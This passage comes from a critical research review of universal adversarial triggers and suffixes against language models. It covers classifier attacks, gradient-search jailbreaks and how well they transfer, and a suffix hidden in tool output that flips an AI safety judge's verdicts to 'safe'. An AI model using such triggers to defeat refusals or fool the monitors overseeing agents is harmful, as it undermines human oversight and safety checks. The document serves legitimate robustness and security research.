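| SST-2 | 5 | 62.6% | 99.8% | 51.0% | 75.4% |
| SST-2 | 7 | 87.9% | 74.0% | 51.2% | 62.6% |
| Hate speech | 3 | 79.1% | 78.0% | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Hate speech | 5 | 57.2% | 73.0% | 37.8% | 55.4% |
| Hate speech | 7 | 74.7% | 76.2% | 43.3% | 59.8% |

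The stronger LinkPrompt triggers beat AToP in four of the six rows, once by only 0.2 points, while the average LinkPrompt trigger beats it in only one row. Xu and Wang selected these triggers for another purpose, so the table is not a fair comparison of the methods, but it does show how much an attack's success depends on which trigger the attacker ends up with.

The same caution applies to trigger length. Xu and Wang found that longer AToP triggers did better on almost every task, while five-token LinkPrompt triggers could match seven-token AToP triggers. They suggest that linking the words lets an attacker use a shorter trigger. The stronger five-token LinkPrompt triggers beat AToP's seven-token ones on SST-2 and came within two points of them on hate speech. But five-token LinkPrompt triggers averaged 75.4% on SST-2 and 55.4% on hate speech, well below AToP's 87.9% and 74.7%.

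The rates near 100% are hard to explain for a single trigger. On SST-2, a trigger that always forces the same answer flips only about half of the correct predictions. To flip 99.8%, one trigger would have to make the classifier call nearly every good review bad and nearly every bad review good. Even Shi and colleagues' most harmful template made the model wrong only 67% of the time. On the news task, which has four topics, a trigger that always forces the same topic would flip only about 75%.

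A trigger could work like a negation and reverse the classifier's judgement, but LinkPrompt's objective is not designed to produce this effect. Such rates could also result from counting an attack as successful if any one of several triggers works, as in AToP's original results. Xu and Wang's formula includes only one trigger, so this second explanation remains a guess.

### Choosing α without seeing the task

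The best value of $\alpha$ differs from task to task, and Xu and Wang mention no separate data for choosing it. They plot the success rate for every value and mark those that beat AToP. But LinkPrompt's attacker is assumed to have neither the victim's classifier nor its data, so the attacker cannot find out which value works best against that classifier. The relevant figure is therefore the success rate of one fixed $\alpha$ on all six tasks.

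Picking the best of several $\alpha$ values also favours LinkPrompt by chance. If $\alpha$ made no difference, AToP and five LinkPrompt settings would be six equally good searches with random variation, and one of the LinkPrompt settings would give the best result five times out of six. If the six tasks were independent, LinkPrompt would win on all of them with probability $(5/6)^6$, about 33%. Averaging each result over five runs, as Xu and Wang did, reduces the random variation but does not remove this advantage.

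Small changes to the search seem to produce very different triggers. When Xu and Wang tried three-token triggers on classifiers built from BERT, moving from $\alpha = 0$ to 0.01 changed the success rate on SST-2 by 20 points, even though fluency has almost no influence on the search at 0.01. Some of LinkPrompt's advantage over AToP may therefore come from having more searches to choose from. An attacker who can test triggers on a similar classifier could also run several searches and keep the best trigger, but a fair comparison would give AToP the same number of attempts.

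### Are the triggers more readable?

These are some of the triggers that Xu and Wang show:

| Length | LinkPrompt | AToP |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Loading Results View | organisers Crimes Against |
| 3 | Advertisement Copy Paste | disorder.[ edit |
| 5 | Related Articles Sega Console Controller | Yourselves Share Skip Disable JavaScript |
| 7 | goats VIDEOS Related Crash Video Leaves Teen | . Shoppers reprene Issue Ratings Latest Corporate |

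LinkPrompt's triggers contain fewer stray symbols and broken words than AToP's, and "Crash Video Leaves Teen" could come from a headline, but they are still not sentences. "Related Articles Sega Console Controller" is two stock phrases side by side, which would probably score well on an average of raw probabilities. The difference is smallest for short triggers. "Loading Results View" is hardly more fluent than "Videos Loading Replay", which AToP found without using a fluency loss.

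Xu and Wang measured naturalness in two ways. One is a similarity score between the original text and the text with the trigger. A separate model turns each text into a vector, $v$ for the original and $u$ for the altered text, and the score depends on the angle between them:

$$\text{sim}(u, v) = 1 - \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}\right)$$

Identical directions have a similarity score of 1, an angle of 26 degrees gives about 0.86, and a right angle gives 0.5. Xu and Wang report that LinkPrompt's triggers have success rates comparable to AToP's and higher similarity scores.

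This score compares whole texts, so it is a poor measure of the trigger's own fluency. A string of symbols that barely changes the text's vector would score well, while a fluent phrase about a car crash might score badly because it introduces a new subject. The same five words will also usually shift a long review's vector less than a short one's. The score is more useful for checking whether a trigger has changed a text's meaning, which is how the fact-checking researchers used theirs.

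For the other measure, Xu and Wang showed ChatGPT two versions of each input, one with an AToP trigger and one with a LinkPrompt trigger, and asked which was more natural. They used 300 inputs from each of four tasks. The table shows how often ChatGPT chose the LinkPrompt version.

| Task | 3-token triggers | 5-token triggers | 7-token triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 51.85% | 76.82% | 60.71% |
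| SST-2 | 90.42% | 92.80% | 88.05% |
| Hate speech | 75.90% | 90.78% | 83.34% |
| Fake reviews | 55.23% | 73.51% | 70.45% |

LinkPrompt won more than half of the comparisons in every case, but its version always came second in the prompt, so a judge biased toward the second option would favour it. If ChatGPT chose the second text regardless of content in 40% of comparisons and split the rest evenly, LinkPrompt would win 70% of the time. A bias of that size could explain about a third of the figures in the table, though not the ones around 90%. Running every comparison in both orders would have shown whether position affected the results.

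The comparison on 300 inputs is also better evidence about particular triggers than about the method. A single clumsy AToP trigger could lose on all 300, and the paper does not state how many different triggers were used. The comparison omits IMDB and fake news.

No independent group seems to have repeated these tests. Arockiaraj and colleagues had the same goal two years later, but they compared their triggers with those of Wallace and colleagues, not LinkPrompt's. Xu and Wang list among their limitations that human evaluations found their triggers lacked naturalness. They give no figures, so we can't tell whether readers would find LinkPrompt's triggers more or less natural than those of Song and colleagues, which made more than half of the texts look unnatural or doubtful.

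## Whether triggers carry over to other models, including chat models

The success rates given so far for AToP and LinkPrompt assume that the attacker searched for triggers on the same pre-trained model that the victim later fine-tuned. But an attacker may not know which model that is, or may be targeting a commercial model whose weights are secret. The trigger then has to transfer, which means it must work on a model other than the one used to find it.

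To show that a trigger transfers to a second model, its success rate must be compared with how often that model gives harmful replies without the trigger. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, found that Koala-7B, an open chat model, gave harmful replies to 32% of the harmful requests in one standard collection before any attack. If a trigger raised that rate to 40%, only 8 percentage points would be due to the trigger.

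A classifier's attack success rate already excludes the examples it got wrong before the attack, but a transfer test still needs a comparison with random words and several independent searches. When Meade and colleagues ran one search method three times on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the triggers' success rates on that model averaged 50.0%, with a standard deviation of 30.0 points, and the best reached 84.6%. A study that tests only one trigger could report a rate almost anywhere in that range, and a study that keeps the best of several will report one near the top.

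### From one classifier to another

Early evidence for transfer looked strong. Wallace and colleagues found one-word triggers for natural language inference on two models, and these also cut accuracy on entailment pairs to nearly zero on a third model that represented words differently. Song and colleagues generated phrases to attack a recurrent network, and these also lowered the accuracy of a BERT-based sentiment classifier, by widely varying amounts.

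The inference result may have little to do with shared weaknesses, because any competent model might answer "contradiction" when "nobody" is added before the hypothesis. This objection applies less to the sentiment result, although a phrase like "a flat explosion empty over" is not quite neutral about a film.

Xu and colleagues had already found that AToP's triggers from RoBERTa had some effect on BERT. Xu and Wang tested this more systematically by adding triggers found on RoBERTa-large to the inputs of classifiers built on BERT-large. They used six tasks, three trigger lengths and six values of α, the weight on fluency, where α = 0 again stands for AToP. The table gives success rates averaged over the six tasks.

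| Trigger length | AToP | LinkPrompt, weakest to strongest α | Tasks on which some LinkPrompt α beats AToP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60.8% | 38.4% to 43.9% | 1 of 6 |
| 5 | 44.9% | 47.6% to 50.0% | 6 of 6 |
| 7 | 49.1% | 51.8% to 58.4% | 6 of 6 |

Xu and Wang conclude that LinkPrompt transfers better than AToP on most datasets, especially with longer triggers. The last column overstates LinkPrompt's advantage because it allows a different α for each task. The averages don't have this problem, and they show every LinkPrompt setting beating AToP by roughly 3 to 9 points with five or seven tokens. If α made no difference, AToP would have a 1 in 36 chance of having the lowest of the six averages at both lengths.

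The three-token results don't fit this pattern. With three tokens, AToP leads every LinkPrompt setting by more than 16 points, and it would be odd for fluency to help at five tokens but do so much harm at three. A few triggers may be much better than the rest. Because the triggers do not depend on the task, one that happened to work well could raise the success rate on all six tasks. Xu and Wang averaged over five runs but do not state whether each run used a new trigger.

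They also give no random-word rates for BERT. On SST-2, AToP's three-token triggers flipped 64.3% of correct predictions on BERT, compared with 52.2% on RoBERTa in the later test of a text filter. The two tests may have used different triggers, but a trigger would normally work best on the model used to find it. BERT classifiers may therefore be easy to disrupt with any odd text. Even on RoBERTa, random five-word strings flipped 33.0% of correct predictions on film-review sentences when Xu and colleagues allowed three tries. A transferred rate of 40% on that task may therefore be only weak evidence that the triggers carry over. The transferred rates of 32% to 69% on news topics are more convincing, because random strings flipped only 5.6% of predictions there.

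BERT is also an easy target for transfer because it resembles RoBERTa in structure, training data and training method, and the classifiers in this test had the same few-shot training and templates.

### Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 as classifiers

Llama 2 differs more from RoBERTa, because it generates text instead of filling in blanks. To use it as a classifier, Xu and Wang wrote an instruction to predict the blank, added worked examples, and fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight version with LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights. They then tested randomly chosen LinkPrompt triggers. This time they also tested random words for comparison, which makes this the best-controlled of their transfer results. The triggers did clearly better than the random words, though the rates appear only in charts. The wording of the template mattered much less than it had on RoBERTa and BERT.

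LinkPrompt tested its triggers on GPT-3.5-turbo, OpenAI's commercial model. The researchers could not fine-tune this model in the same way, so they gave it the instruction and added five-token triggers made with α = 0.05. They did not include random words as a control.

| Task | Accuracy without trigger | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| News topics | 68.10% | 62.05% |
| SST-2 | 92.48% | 23.82% |
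| Hate speech | 68.60% | 39.94% |
| IMDB | 86.80% | 51.04% |
| Fake news | 54.87% | 64.23% |
| Fake reviews | 58.03% | 39.85% |

The success rate is highest on fake news, but it is least informative there because GPT-3.5 classified only 54.87% of these texts correctly, hardly better than guessing between two labels. Suppose half the texts are fake and the model labels 90% of them all "real". With 55% accuracy, about 47 of every 55 correct answers would be "real". Any added words that made every text look suspicious enough for the model to answer "fake" would then flip those 47 answers, giving a success rate of about 86%.

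SST-2 is a better test because GPT-3.5 does the task well. The triggers flipped 23.82% of its correct predictions there, a smaller share than random strings flipped on RoBERTa. The IMDB result is more striking, since five words are a tiny part of a long review and random strings flipped only 8.1% of those predictions on RoBERTa. Both comparisons are rough because the models and the number of tries differ.

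The scoring may also have inflated the rates. For both Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, Xu and Wang counted an answer as correct only if the right label appeared in the first five tokens of the reply. A chat model that began by remarking on the strange words would be marked wrong, even if it then gave the right label. They do not report how many errors were wrong labels and how many were missing labels.

### Gradient search on chat models

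With chat models, an attacker usually wants an answer to a request the model was trained to refuse. There is no label to flip, so the attacker needs a different loss. Greedy coordinate gradient search, which Zou and colleagues introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), uses a loss that falls as the model becomes more likely to begin its reply by agreeing to the request. A model that has started to comply will often continue, because it chooses each new word to fit the words before it.

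The rest closely follows the search for classifier triggers, with the same first-order estimate and the same check by forward passes. But Wallace and colleagues worked through the trigger from left to right, while this method looks for changes at every position in each round and keeps the best one it tests.

Averaging the loss over several harmful requests makes the trigger universal over requests. Zou and colleagues also averaged it over several models, hoping that a trigger that works on all of them will exploit something they share with models outside the group. The models in a group need to split text into the same tokens. Otherwise, the gradients for token number 500 would refer to different words in different models, and adding them would make no sense.

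Zou and colleagues reported that triggers found using groups of open Vicuna and Guanaco models also worked on other models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If this happened reliably, anyone with a few open models could prepare attacks on closed ones without access to their weights.

### A test on thirteen open models

Meade and colleagues tested the claim on 13 open chat models released in 2023 and early 2024. Six of them, two each from the Gemma, Llama 2 and Starling families, had safety training through preference optimization, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse replies. The other seven, including Vicuna, Guanaco and Koala, had no such training.

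The researchers took three of the source groups that Zou and colleagues had used and ran three searches on each. They then measured how much each trigger raised the share of harmful replies to 25 requests, compared with the same requests without a trigger. They counted negative differences as zero, which can only raise the average gain.

The triggers transferred inconsistently. Those from the two Vicuna-only groups worked to some extent on Guanaco-7B, and those from two of the three groups transferred somewhat to MPT-7B-Chat. The six preference-trained models resisted best, and the mean gain was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β. OpenChat-3.5-7B also resisted, although it was not one of those six.

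An attacker might do better by searching for triggers directly on preference-trained models, so Meade and colleagues also tried nine groups of these models as sources. None produced triggers that transferred consistently. Triggers did not even transfer between the 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, in either direction.

Some of these searches failed even on the model they were run on. Triggers found on Llama2-13B-Chat raised that model's share of harmful replies by an average of only 4.0 points. Two of the three produced no harmful reply to any of the 25 requests, so the third must have worked on just three of them. These triggers are a poor test of transfer because they hardly work on their own model. The Vicuna triggers are better evidence, because searches on Vicuna-7B usually succeed. In a separate check, three of them averaged 88.5% on that model.

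### Why the two studies disagree

Meade and colleagues do not dispute the original measurements and reproduced part of them, including the transfer to GPT-3.5, but they found little transfer to GPT-4. They put less weight on closed models because a company can add filters or train against known triggers without telling anyone. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of target models, because the original study did not test transfer to open models with this kind of safety training.

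Results also depend on how success is judged. Zou and colleagues counted a reply as a success if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases. For their main results, Meade and colleagues used Llama-Guard, a model trained to recognise harmful text. In one of their examples, a trigger led a Starling model to answer a request about shoplifting with advice on how to avoid theft. A search for refusal phrases would probably count that reply as a success, even though it wouldn't help anyone shoplift. Llama-Guard is also limited, because it classifies replies by whether they are harmful and doesn't measure whether they would help with the request.

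Their conclusion depends on the standards they set for an attack. They call a search reliable if most runs produce a good trigger, and transfer consistent if triggers from one source work on most other models. But an attacker may need only one trigger that works on one widely used model.

The number of searches limits what the researchers can rule out. If one search in ten produced a trigger that worked on Llama2-7B-Chat, nine independent searches, three on each of the original groups, would still have a 39% chance of finding none. The researchers say explicitly that they do not claim such triggers cannot exist, only that this search does not find them reliably. A revised version of the paper appeared in 2025 under the milder title *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*.

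### Refusing is easier to learn than resisting

The same study shows that a model that rarely gives harmful replies can still be easy to attack with triggers. Meade and colleagues fine-tuned the pre-trained Llama 2 model, which had no chat or safety training, on replies written by Llama2-7B-Chat to see whether it would inherit that model's resistance. Without a trigger, the fine-tuned model gave harmful replies to only 0.2% of the requests across five collections, compared with 0.0% for Llama2-7B-Chat. But trigger searches on the fine-tuned model succeeded within a few steps, while searches on Llama2-7B-Chat were slow and often failed.

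Two other models the researchers fine-tuned on examples of safe replies behaved in much the same way. Triggers found on other models also transferred better to models trained by imitation. For this comparison, the researchers searched for triggers on 21 sources and reported the best one for each target, so the rates apply to an attacker who can try many triggers.

Preference training is a plausible reason for the difference, but the models also had different system prompts. Meade and colleagues gave the Llama 2, Starling and OpenChat models a long prompt telling them to avoid harmful content, while Vicuna and Guanaco got only a general instruction to be helpful. This might explain why OpenChat resisted without preference training for safety. It can't be the whole explanation, because the fine-tuned copies were easy to attack even with the long prompt, and the Gemma models resisted without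 any system prompt.

Triggers rarely carried over to new models, but they carried over much better to new requests, at least on models that were easy to attack. On four of the models trained by imitation, triggers found with 25 requests raised the rate of harmful replies even more on 25 new requests from the same collection. They also worked on hate speech and controversial opinions, which the search had not used.

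### One model, many questions

A trigger can spread between applications that share a model without transferring to another model. Liu, Wang and Xiao studied this in *FlipJev* (October 2026) with Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns typed decisions. A developer sends Jev a text and a question with fixed answer options, such as whether a news item is about sports. Jev gives a probability for each option and writes no text. It works much like a prompt-based classifier whose question can change with every call.

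Jev's weights are secret, so a gradient search is impossible. Liu and colleagues instead used an evolutionary search, which makes random changes to a short suffix and keeps those that help, using only the probabilities that Jev returns. They banned words related to the question's subject so that the suffix would not change the correct answer.

They searched for one suffix on each of nine datasets, using ten texts, and tested it on other texts that Jev had answered correctly and confidently. The suffixes flipped 114 of 264 answers, or 43%, while a neutral note flipped none. Altered versions of the suffixes flipped at most 4%, so the exact words and their order mattered. The neutral note and altered suffixes are better controls than Xu and Wang had for BERT or GPT-3.5, although each dataset had only one search.

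Liu and colleagues then tested each suffix on the other eight datasets, each with its own question. The best of the nine suffixes, found on full scientific papers, flipped 90% to 100% of the answers on five other datasets, including patents and news. Across all 72 combinations of a suffix and a new dataset, an average of 18% of answers flipped, and only 11 combinations reached 50%. Without the best suffix, the average is at most 13%.

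The attack was also tested only on texts whose correct answer was "yes", and the search rewarded a higher probability of "no". A suffix that makes "no" more likely regardless of the question could flip the answers about sports, companies and patents, but it would not change correct "no" answers. Such a suffix would still help someone get spam past a filter that asks whether a message is spam.

The form of the question seems to matter more than its subject. In an earlier experiment with emails, Liu and colleagues asked Jev about the same text both as a true-or-false statement and as a choice between named options. They had searched for trigger suffixes using the true-or-false form. The successful suffixes flipped Jev's answer in 31 of 33 checks on that form, but in only 1 of 33 on the other. A separate search could also find triggers for the named options, but a developer who changed only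 the answer format would probably have avoided the original ones.

Some developers use Jev to judge whether an AI agent has acted safely. On one collection of unsafe agent records, a universal suffix hidden in a tool's output changed 9 of 30 verdicts to "safe". On a second collection, the suffix found there changed only 1 of 30. The first suffix transferred well to the second collection, lowering danger scores about as much as the second suffix did, but it probably changed few verdicts there.

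### Triggers that make answers worse

Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Preferences as Vulnerability Signals*, published in November 2026, looked for suffixes that make chat models worse at harmless work, such as mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Their objective resembles AToP's, but instead of a hidden word it makes less probable the token with which the model would otherwise begin its reply. For an instruction $u$, a suffix $z$ and that preferred first token $\hat{y}$, the score is

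$$r(z; u) = \log p(\hat{y} \mid u) - \log p(\hat{y} \mid u, z)$$

If the suffix lowers the probability of the first token from 80% to 4%, the score is ln 20, or about 3. No correct answer is needed, because the reference is the model's own behaviour without the suffix.

A small language model proposes the suffixes, and reinforcement learning rewards it for suffixes that score high. For each target model, Wu and colleagues kept the suffix with the highest score on the instruction that produced it, then added it to every question in nine benchmarks. They tested four open models from 2024 with 7 to 9 billion weights, and benchmark scores fell by an average of 40.2 points. They also repeated the search with five other models as the generator.

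| Target model | Change with the main generator | Range over six generators | Most common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −66.5 points | −8.5 to −66.5 | Reply collapses to very little text (88.0%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −20.5 points | −2.7 to −34.2 | Wrong but well-formed answer (61.2%) |
| Mistral-7B | −27.9 points | −10.1 to −33.3 | Long reply that leaves the task (96.8%) |
| Gemma-2-9B | −45.9 points | −1.1 to −47.7 | Answer in an unusable format (62.8%) |

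(The percentages in the last column are shares of the failures that three people reviewed for each model.)

All 24 combinations of target and generator lowered the average score, so the effect does not depend on one lucky search. The size of the drop does depend on the search, since the average over all 24 is about 23 points, little more than half the main figure of 40.2. Wu and colleagues report no results for random suffixes of the same length, so it is unclear how much of the 40.2-point drop comes from the new objective. They did test suffixes from three jailbreaking methods. Those from BEAST and AmpleGCG changed the average score by only +0.3 and −1.8 points, but those from greedy coordinate gradient search lowered it by 24.3 points, so suffixes made for another purpose can also do a lot of harm.

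It is harder to tell whether the models are failing or following instructions in the suffixes. A suffix that asked for a one-word reply would also make answers much worse, even though the model was doing as told. Handwritten instructions about length, format and caution lowered scores by 12.1 points on average, even when the researchers chose the most damaging one for each model and benchmark. The searched suffixes lower scores by more, but Wu and colleagues share their wording only with vetted researchers, so most readers cannot check how many of them are instructions.

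The suffixes carried over from general instructions to nine unfamiliar benchmarks, but the researchers tested each one only on the model they had chosen it for. The four models also failed in different ways, which might mean that each suffix exploits a weakness specific to its target model. Testing each suffix on the other three models would be a simple way to check.

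## Why triggers work

Researchers have proposed five main explanations for why triggers work. The cause matters because a trigger that exploits a pattern in the training data should transfer to other models trained on similar data, while one that exploits a quirk of one model's weights should not.

| Explanation | Claim | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset artefacts | The trigger's words mostly occurred with one label in the task's training data | Such words should work without any search |
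| Web-page residue | The pre-training text contained stray buttons and code from web pages | Models trained on cleaner text should resist these triggers |
| Displacement | The trigger moves the vector from which the model produces its answer | The size and direction of the move should predict success |
| Geometry | The trigger's vector lies among those of the texts the attacker wants | The closer a trigger is to those texts, the better it should work |
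| Attention | The trigger crowds out the rest of the input | Cutting off the flow of information from the trigger should stop the attack |

### Words that go with one label

Wallace and colleagues tested the first explanation on SNLI, the inference dataset. For every word in the hypotheses, they computed the pointwise mutual information with each label:

$$\text{PMI}(w, y) = \log \frac{p(w, y)}{p(w)\,p(y)}$$

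This score is zero if the word is equally common under every label. Suppose a third of the hypotheses are contradictions, and a word appears in 1,000 hypotheses, 900 of them contradictions. Its score for "contradiction" is ln(0.9/0.333), or about 1. The researchers added 100 to every count to keep rare words from reaching the top by chance. A word seen ten times, always in contradictions, would then score only 0.06.

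All ten trigger words that pushed predictions towards "contradiction" ranked in the top 3% for that label, and "nobody" ranked first. Eight of the ten for "neutral" were in the top 2%. The words for "entailment" fit this pattern less well, and "conspicuous" ranked below three quarters of the vocabulary, but triggers for that label hardly worked.

The better evidence is that top-ranked words work without a search. Putting "no", "tv" or "naked" in front of the hypothesis lowered one model's accuracy on entailment pairs from 89.46% to between 1% and 4%. Adding "no" may change the correct answer, as "nobody" may, but "tv" doesn't negate anything. People wrote these hypotheses on request, and someone asked to contradict a photo caption may well write that the person in the photo is watching TV.

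Wallace and colleagues also suggest why triggers rarely produce "entailment". Models tend to predict that label when the hypothesis repeats words from the premise, and a fixed trigger can't repeat the words of every premise. This doesn't explain why contradiction pairs are also hard to turn neutral. "Championship" turned nearly all entailment pairs neutral, but "joyously", which ranks in the top 0.3% for "neutral", left 70.93% of contradiction pairs unchanged. The hypotheses in those pairs may already contain strong contradiction words that one added word can't outweigh.

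The researchers did not run this analysis on the sentiment triggers. The words in "zoning tapping fiennes" are so rare in film reviews that the smoothed score would probably miss any association they have with a label.

### Questions cut down to one word

Word association explains less of the reading-comprehension attack. The "why" trigger contains "because", the word most strongly associated with the text just before the answer to a "why" question. But one "who" trigger contains "how", which never occurs in the four words before the answer to a "who" question.

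To test the idea, Wallace and colleagues built triggers from the ten words most typical of the text around each kind of answer. They drew 20 random combinations per question type and kept the best. The table compares these with triggers found using two models. The two-model triggers did worse than the single-model ones given earlier on every question type except "why".

| Question type | Planted answer alone | With typical words | With searched words | With searched words, shuffled |
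|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 0.6% | 0.0% | 31.6% | 1.7% |
| Who | 13.8% | 25.5% | 34.4% | 27.8% |
| When | 28.6% | 29.1% | 39.4% | 21.2% |
| Where | 16.9% | 19.9% | 42.9% | 34.8% |

Typical words added 12 points on "who" questions and almost nothing on the others. The comparison is slightly unfair because the typical words were also put in random order. On "why" questions, the searched trigger also fails when its words are shuffled, so word order could fully explain the typical words' failure there. Word order can't fully explain their failure on "where" questions, because the searched words do much better than the typical ones even when shuffled.

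The best of ten shuffles of the trigger came within four points of the original's success rate on every question type except "why", so the trigger can work in more than one order. Its position also matters. Moving it from the start of the paragraph to the end cut success on "who" questions from 34.4% to 13.5%, but raised it on "why" questions from 31.6% to 37.4%.

In a further test that points to a different shortcut, the researchers reduced every question to its question word, so that "when was the battle?" became "when?". The attack succeeded on 100% of "who", "when" and "where" questions and 96.0% of "why" questions. They conclude that the models select an answer of the right type, such as a name or a date, and that the trigger makes the planted answer look like the best fit.

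A reader asked only "who?" would also have no reason to prefer one name over another, so choosing the planted name is hardly a mistake. The result is still informative because the paragraph usually contains other names and the model never chose them. With the full question, the attack fails more than half the time, so the rest of the question does affect the answer. Wallace and colleagues do not report how often the model would choose the planted answer to a one-word question without the searched words, which would show how much of the 100% comes from the trigger.

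### Leftovers from web pages

AToP's search uses no labelled data, so associations with a task's labels can't explain which triggers it finds. Xu and colleagues noticed that many of them, such as "Videos Loading Replay" and "Email Cancel Send", look like the buttons and menus of a web page. They attribute the resemblance to false associations that the model learned from internet text that wasn't properly cleaned before pre-training. They base this explanation on reading the triggers and report no test of it.

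Not all 18 of their triggers fit this pattern. "Organisers Crimes Against" looks more like part of a news story, and Xu and Wang found "Armageddon NASA Goddard unar Exploration" with a similar search. Most of PromptAttack's templates for the same model, such as "Cue imperfect packets perfume Ner", look nothing like a web page either. Readers who expect a menu can also easily see one in any list of words like "Share" and "Details".

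BERT provides a rough test because it learned from books and the text of Wikipedia articles, which should contain few button labels. If leftover web-page text were the cause, AToP's triggers should be weaker on BERT. The all-purpose three-token set, in which all three triggers look like web-page interface text, averaged 29.3% on RoBERTa classifiers and 29.8% on BERT classifiers. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because Xu and colleagues did not measure how often random words flip BERT's predictions.

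The strangest-looking part of a trigger may have no effect. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) used gradient search to find ten-token prompts that made Pythia, an open language model, write a chosen continuation. They then deleted tokens one at a time and could shorten 73.2% of the prompts without changing the output. Digits, punctuation, code fragments and similar tokens made up 46.6% of the deleted tokens but only 24.1% of those that had to stay. Many of the remaining tokens were fillers that many unrelated tokens could replace. Removing "<iframe" from an AToP trigger would therefore test whether it matters there.

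Rakotonirina and colleagues also compared their prompts with Pythia's training text, which is public. Most pairs of neighbouring tokens in the prompts never occurred there, but the pair formed by the prompt's last token and the continuation's first token was about as common as pairs in ordinary text. Repeating this count for AToP triggers found on a model with public training data would show whether the triggers copy strings from web pages.

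Matching strings would not prove that the strings cause the weakness, however. For that, researchers could train two small models, one on raw web pages and one on the same pages with menus and code removed, and run AToP's search on both. There are three outcomes to look for:

- If triggers from the second model are much weaker, the residue causes much of the vulnerability.
- If they are equally strong but contain different words, the residue only determines what triggers look like.
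- If they still look like menus, the explanation is wrong.

A simpler check would be to add random button labels to reviews, without any search, and compare their effect with that of equally common random words. This would be the counterpart of the "tv" experiment, and neither AToP nor LinkPrompt reports such a test.

Even if page furniture such as button labels turns out to matter, the association the model has learned may be accurate. On a real web page, the text after a row of buttons often has nothing to do with the text before it, so it makes sense for a model to rely less on the earlier text when predicting a hidden word after "Share" or "Replay". AToP's search would favor triggers with this effect because it selects triggers that make the hidden word hard to predict, and a classifier that relies less on the review is easy to mislead.

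### What moves at the blank

A trigger can change a prompt-based classifier's label only by moving the vector at the blank. Xu and colleagues' plots of that vector with and without a trigger therefore show a shift that must occur whenever the attack works. A useful explanation must predict how far the vector moves, in which direction, and whether it moves that way for every text.

In the researchers' backdoor attack, BToP, training pulls the vector at the blank towards one fixed point whenever a certain token appears, whatever the rest of the text. AToP's triggers moved the vector less and succeeded about half the time, while the backdoor succeeded nearly always. This fits the idea that a larger shift flips more labels, but the researchers show the shifts only in two-dimensional plots and give no distances. They also show no plot for random words, which must move the vector somewhat too.

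Research on chat models has a clearer direction to measure, called the refusal direction, along which requests the model refuses differ internally from those it answers. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the suffix property most strongly related to transfer was how far the suffix pushes the model's internal vector away from refusal. For some models, how closely the request itself lined up with the refusal direction also mattered. In a classifier, the equivalent direction would run between the two label words, and Xu and colleagues could have computed the shift along it, $(w_{good} - w_{bad}) \cdot \delta$, for every review.

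### A trigger as a summary of its target

In *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023), Subhash, Bialas and colleagues proposed that a trigger acts like a summary of the texts the attacker wants. They studied the trigger that made GPT-2 write racist text. If the model turns this nonsensical trigger into roughly the same vector as a racist sentence, it will continue as it would after that sentence.

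For ten groups of sentences, they averaged GPT-2's final-layer vectors over the tokens of each sentence. They then reduced the 768 dimensions to between 3 and 250 with UMAP, a compression method designed to keep neighbouring vectors together. The trigger was close to the statements used in the search and to other racist text, and farther from neutral or positive sentences. The mention of an ethnic group can't fully explain this, because some of the positive sentences were about ethnic groups too.

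The map may partly separate polished prose from rough text, because ChatGPT wrote the neutral and positive sentences but apparently not the racist ones. The trigger group consisted of one trigger and three variants with a different last word, which would cluster together under almost any method. Subhash and colleagues themselves warn that compressing the vectors may give an incomplete picture.

They repeated the analysis with triggers meant to produce claims that the Earth is flat and that vaccines are harmful. These triggers were close to the target texts, but also to texts that argued the opposite, and GPT-2 sometimes wrote in favour of vaccination. Both triggers contain words about their subject, such as "earth" and "vaccinated", so they are unsurprisingly close to texts on that subject. At best, these two triggers summarize the topic of the target texts but not their point of view.

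The idea is also hard to apply to AToP, which has no target text for a trigger to summarize. It could apply to sentiment triggers, which might resemble very negative or very positive reviews, but Subhash and colleagues left that for later work.

### Attention to the trigger

Attention is the step in which a language model copies information from one position in a text to another. A trigger can affect the vector at the blank only through attention, so triggers might work by attracting too much of it. Subhash and colleagues looked for this in a sentiment classifier built on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They found no conclusive sign of it, even though a five-word trigger lowered the classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 89.2% to 2.4%.

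Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, found much stronger evidence in chat models, studying suffixes from greedy coordinate gradient search, mainly on Gemma 2 2B. A chat model's input contains a few standard formatting tokens between the user's text and the reply. When the researchers blocked attention from these tokens to the suffix, almost every successful attack failed. Blocking other routes had much less effect. They also copied the attention outputs at these positions from successful attacks into failed ones, and most of the failed attacks then succeeded. These interventions show that the attack depends on this route, which a plot of attention could not show.

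They then measured how much each part of the input contributes there. Let $y$ be everything that attention adds to the vector at the last position before the reply, in one layer, and $y_T$ the part that comes from a set of tokens $T$. The dominance of $T$ is

$$D_T = \frac{y_T \cdot y}{\|y\|^2}$$

and the scores of all tokens add up to 1. If the suffix adds (3, 0) and the request adds (0, 1), then $y$ is (3, 1), and the scores are 0.9 and 0.1. In the experiments, suffixes from the gradient search scored more than 1.5 times as high as other added text, including handwritten jailbreaks, while the request's own contribution nearly vanished.

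This may also explain why some suffixes work on more requests than others. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between a suffix's dominance and the share of requests it worked on was 0.55 in the most predictive layer. The relation persisted when the researchers looked only at failed attacks, so high dominance is not merely a by-product of success. The correlation leaves much of the variation unexplained, and dominance measures only how much a suffix contributes, not what it contributes.

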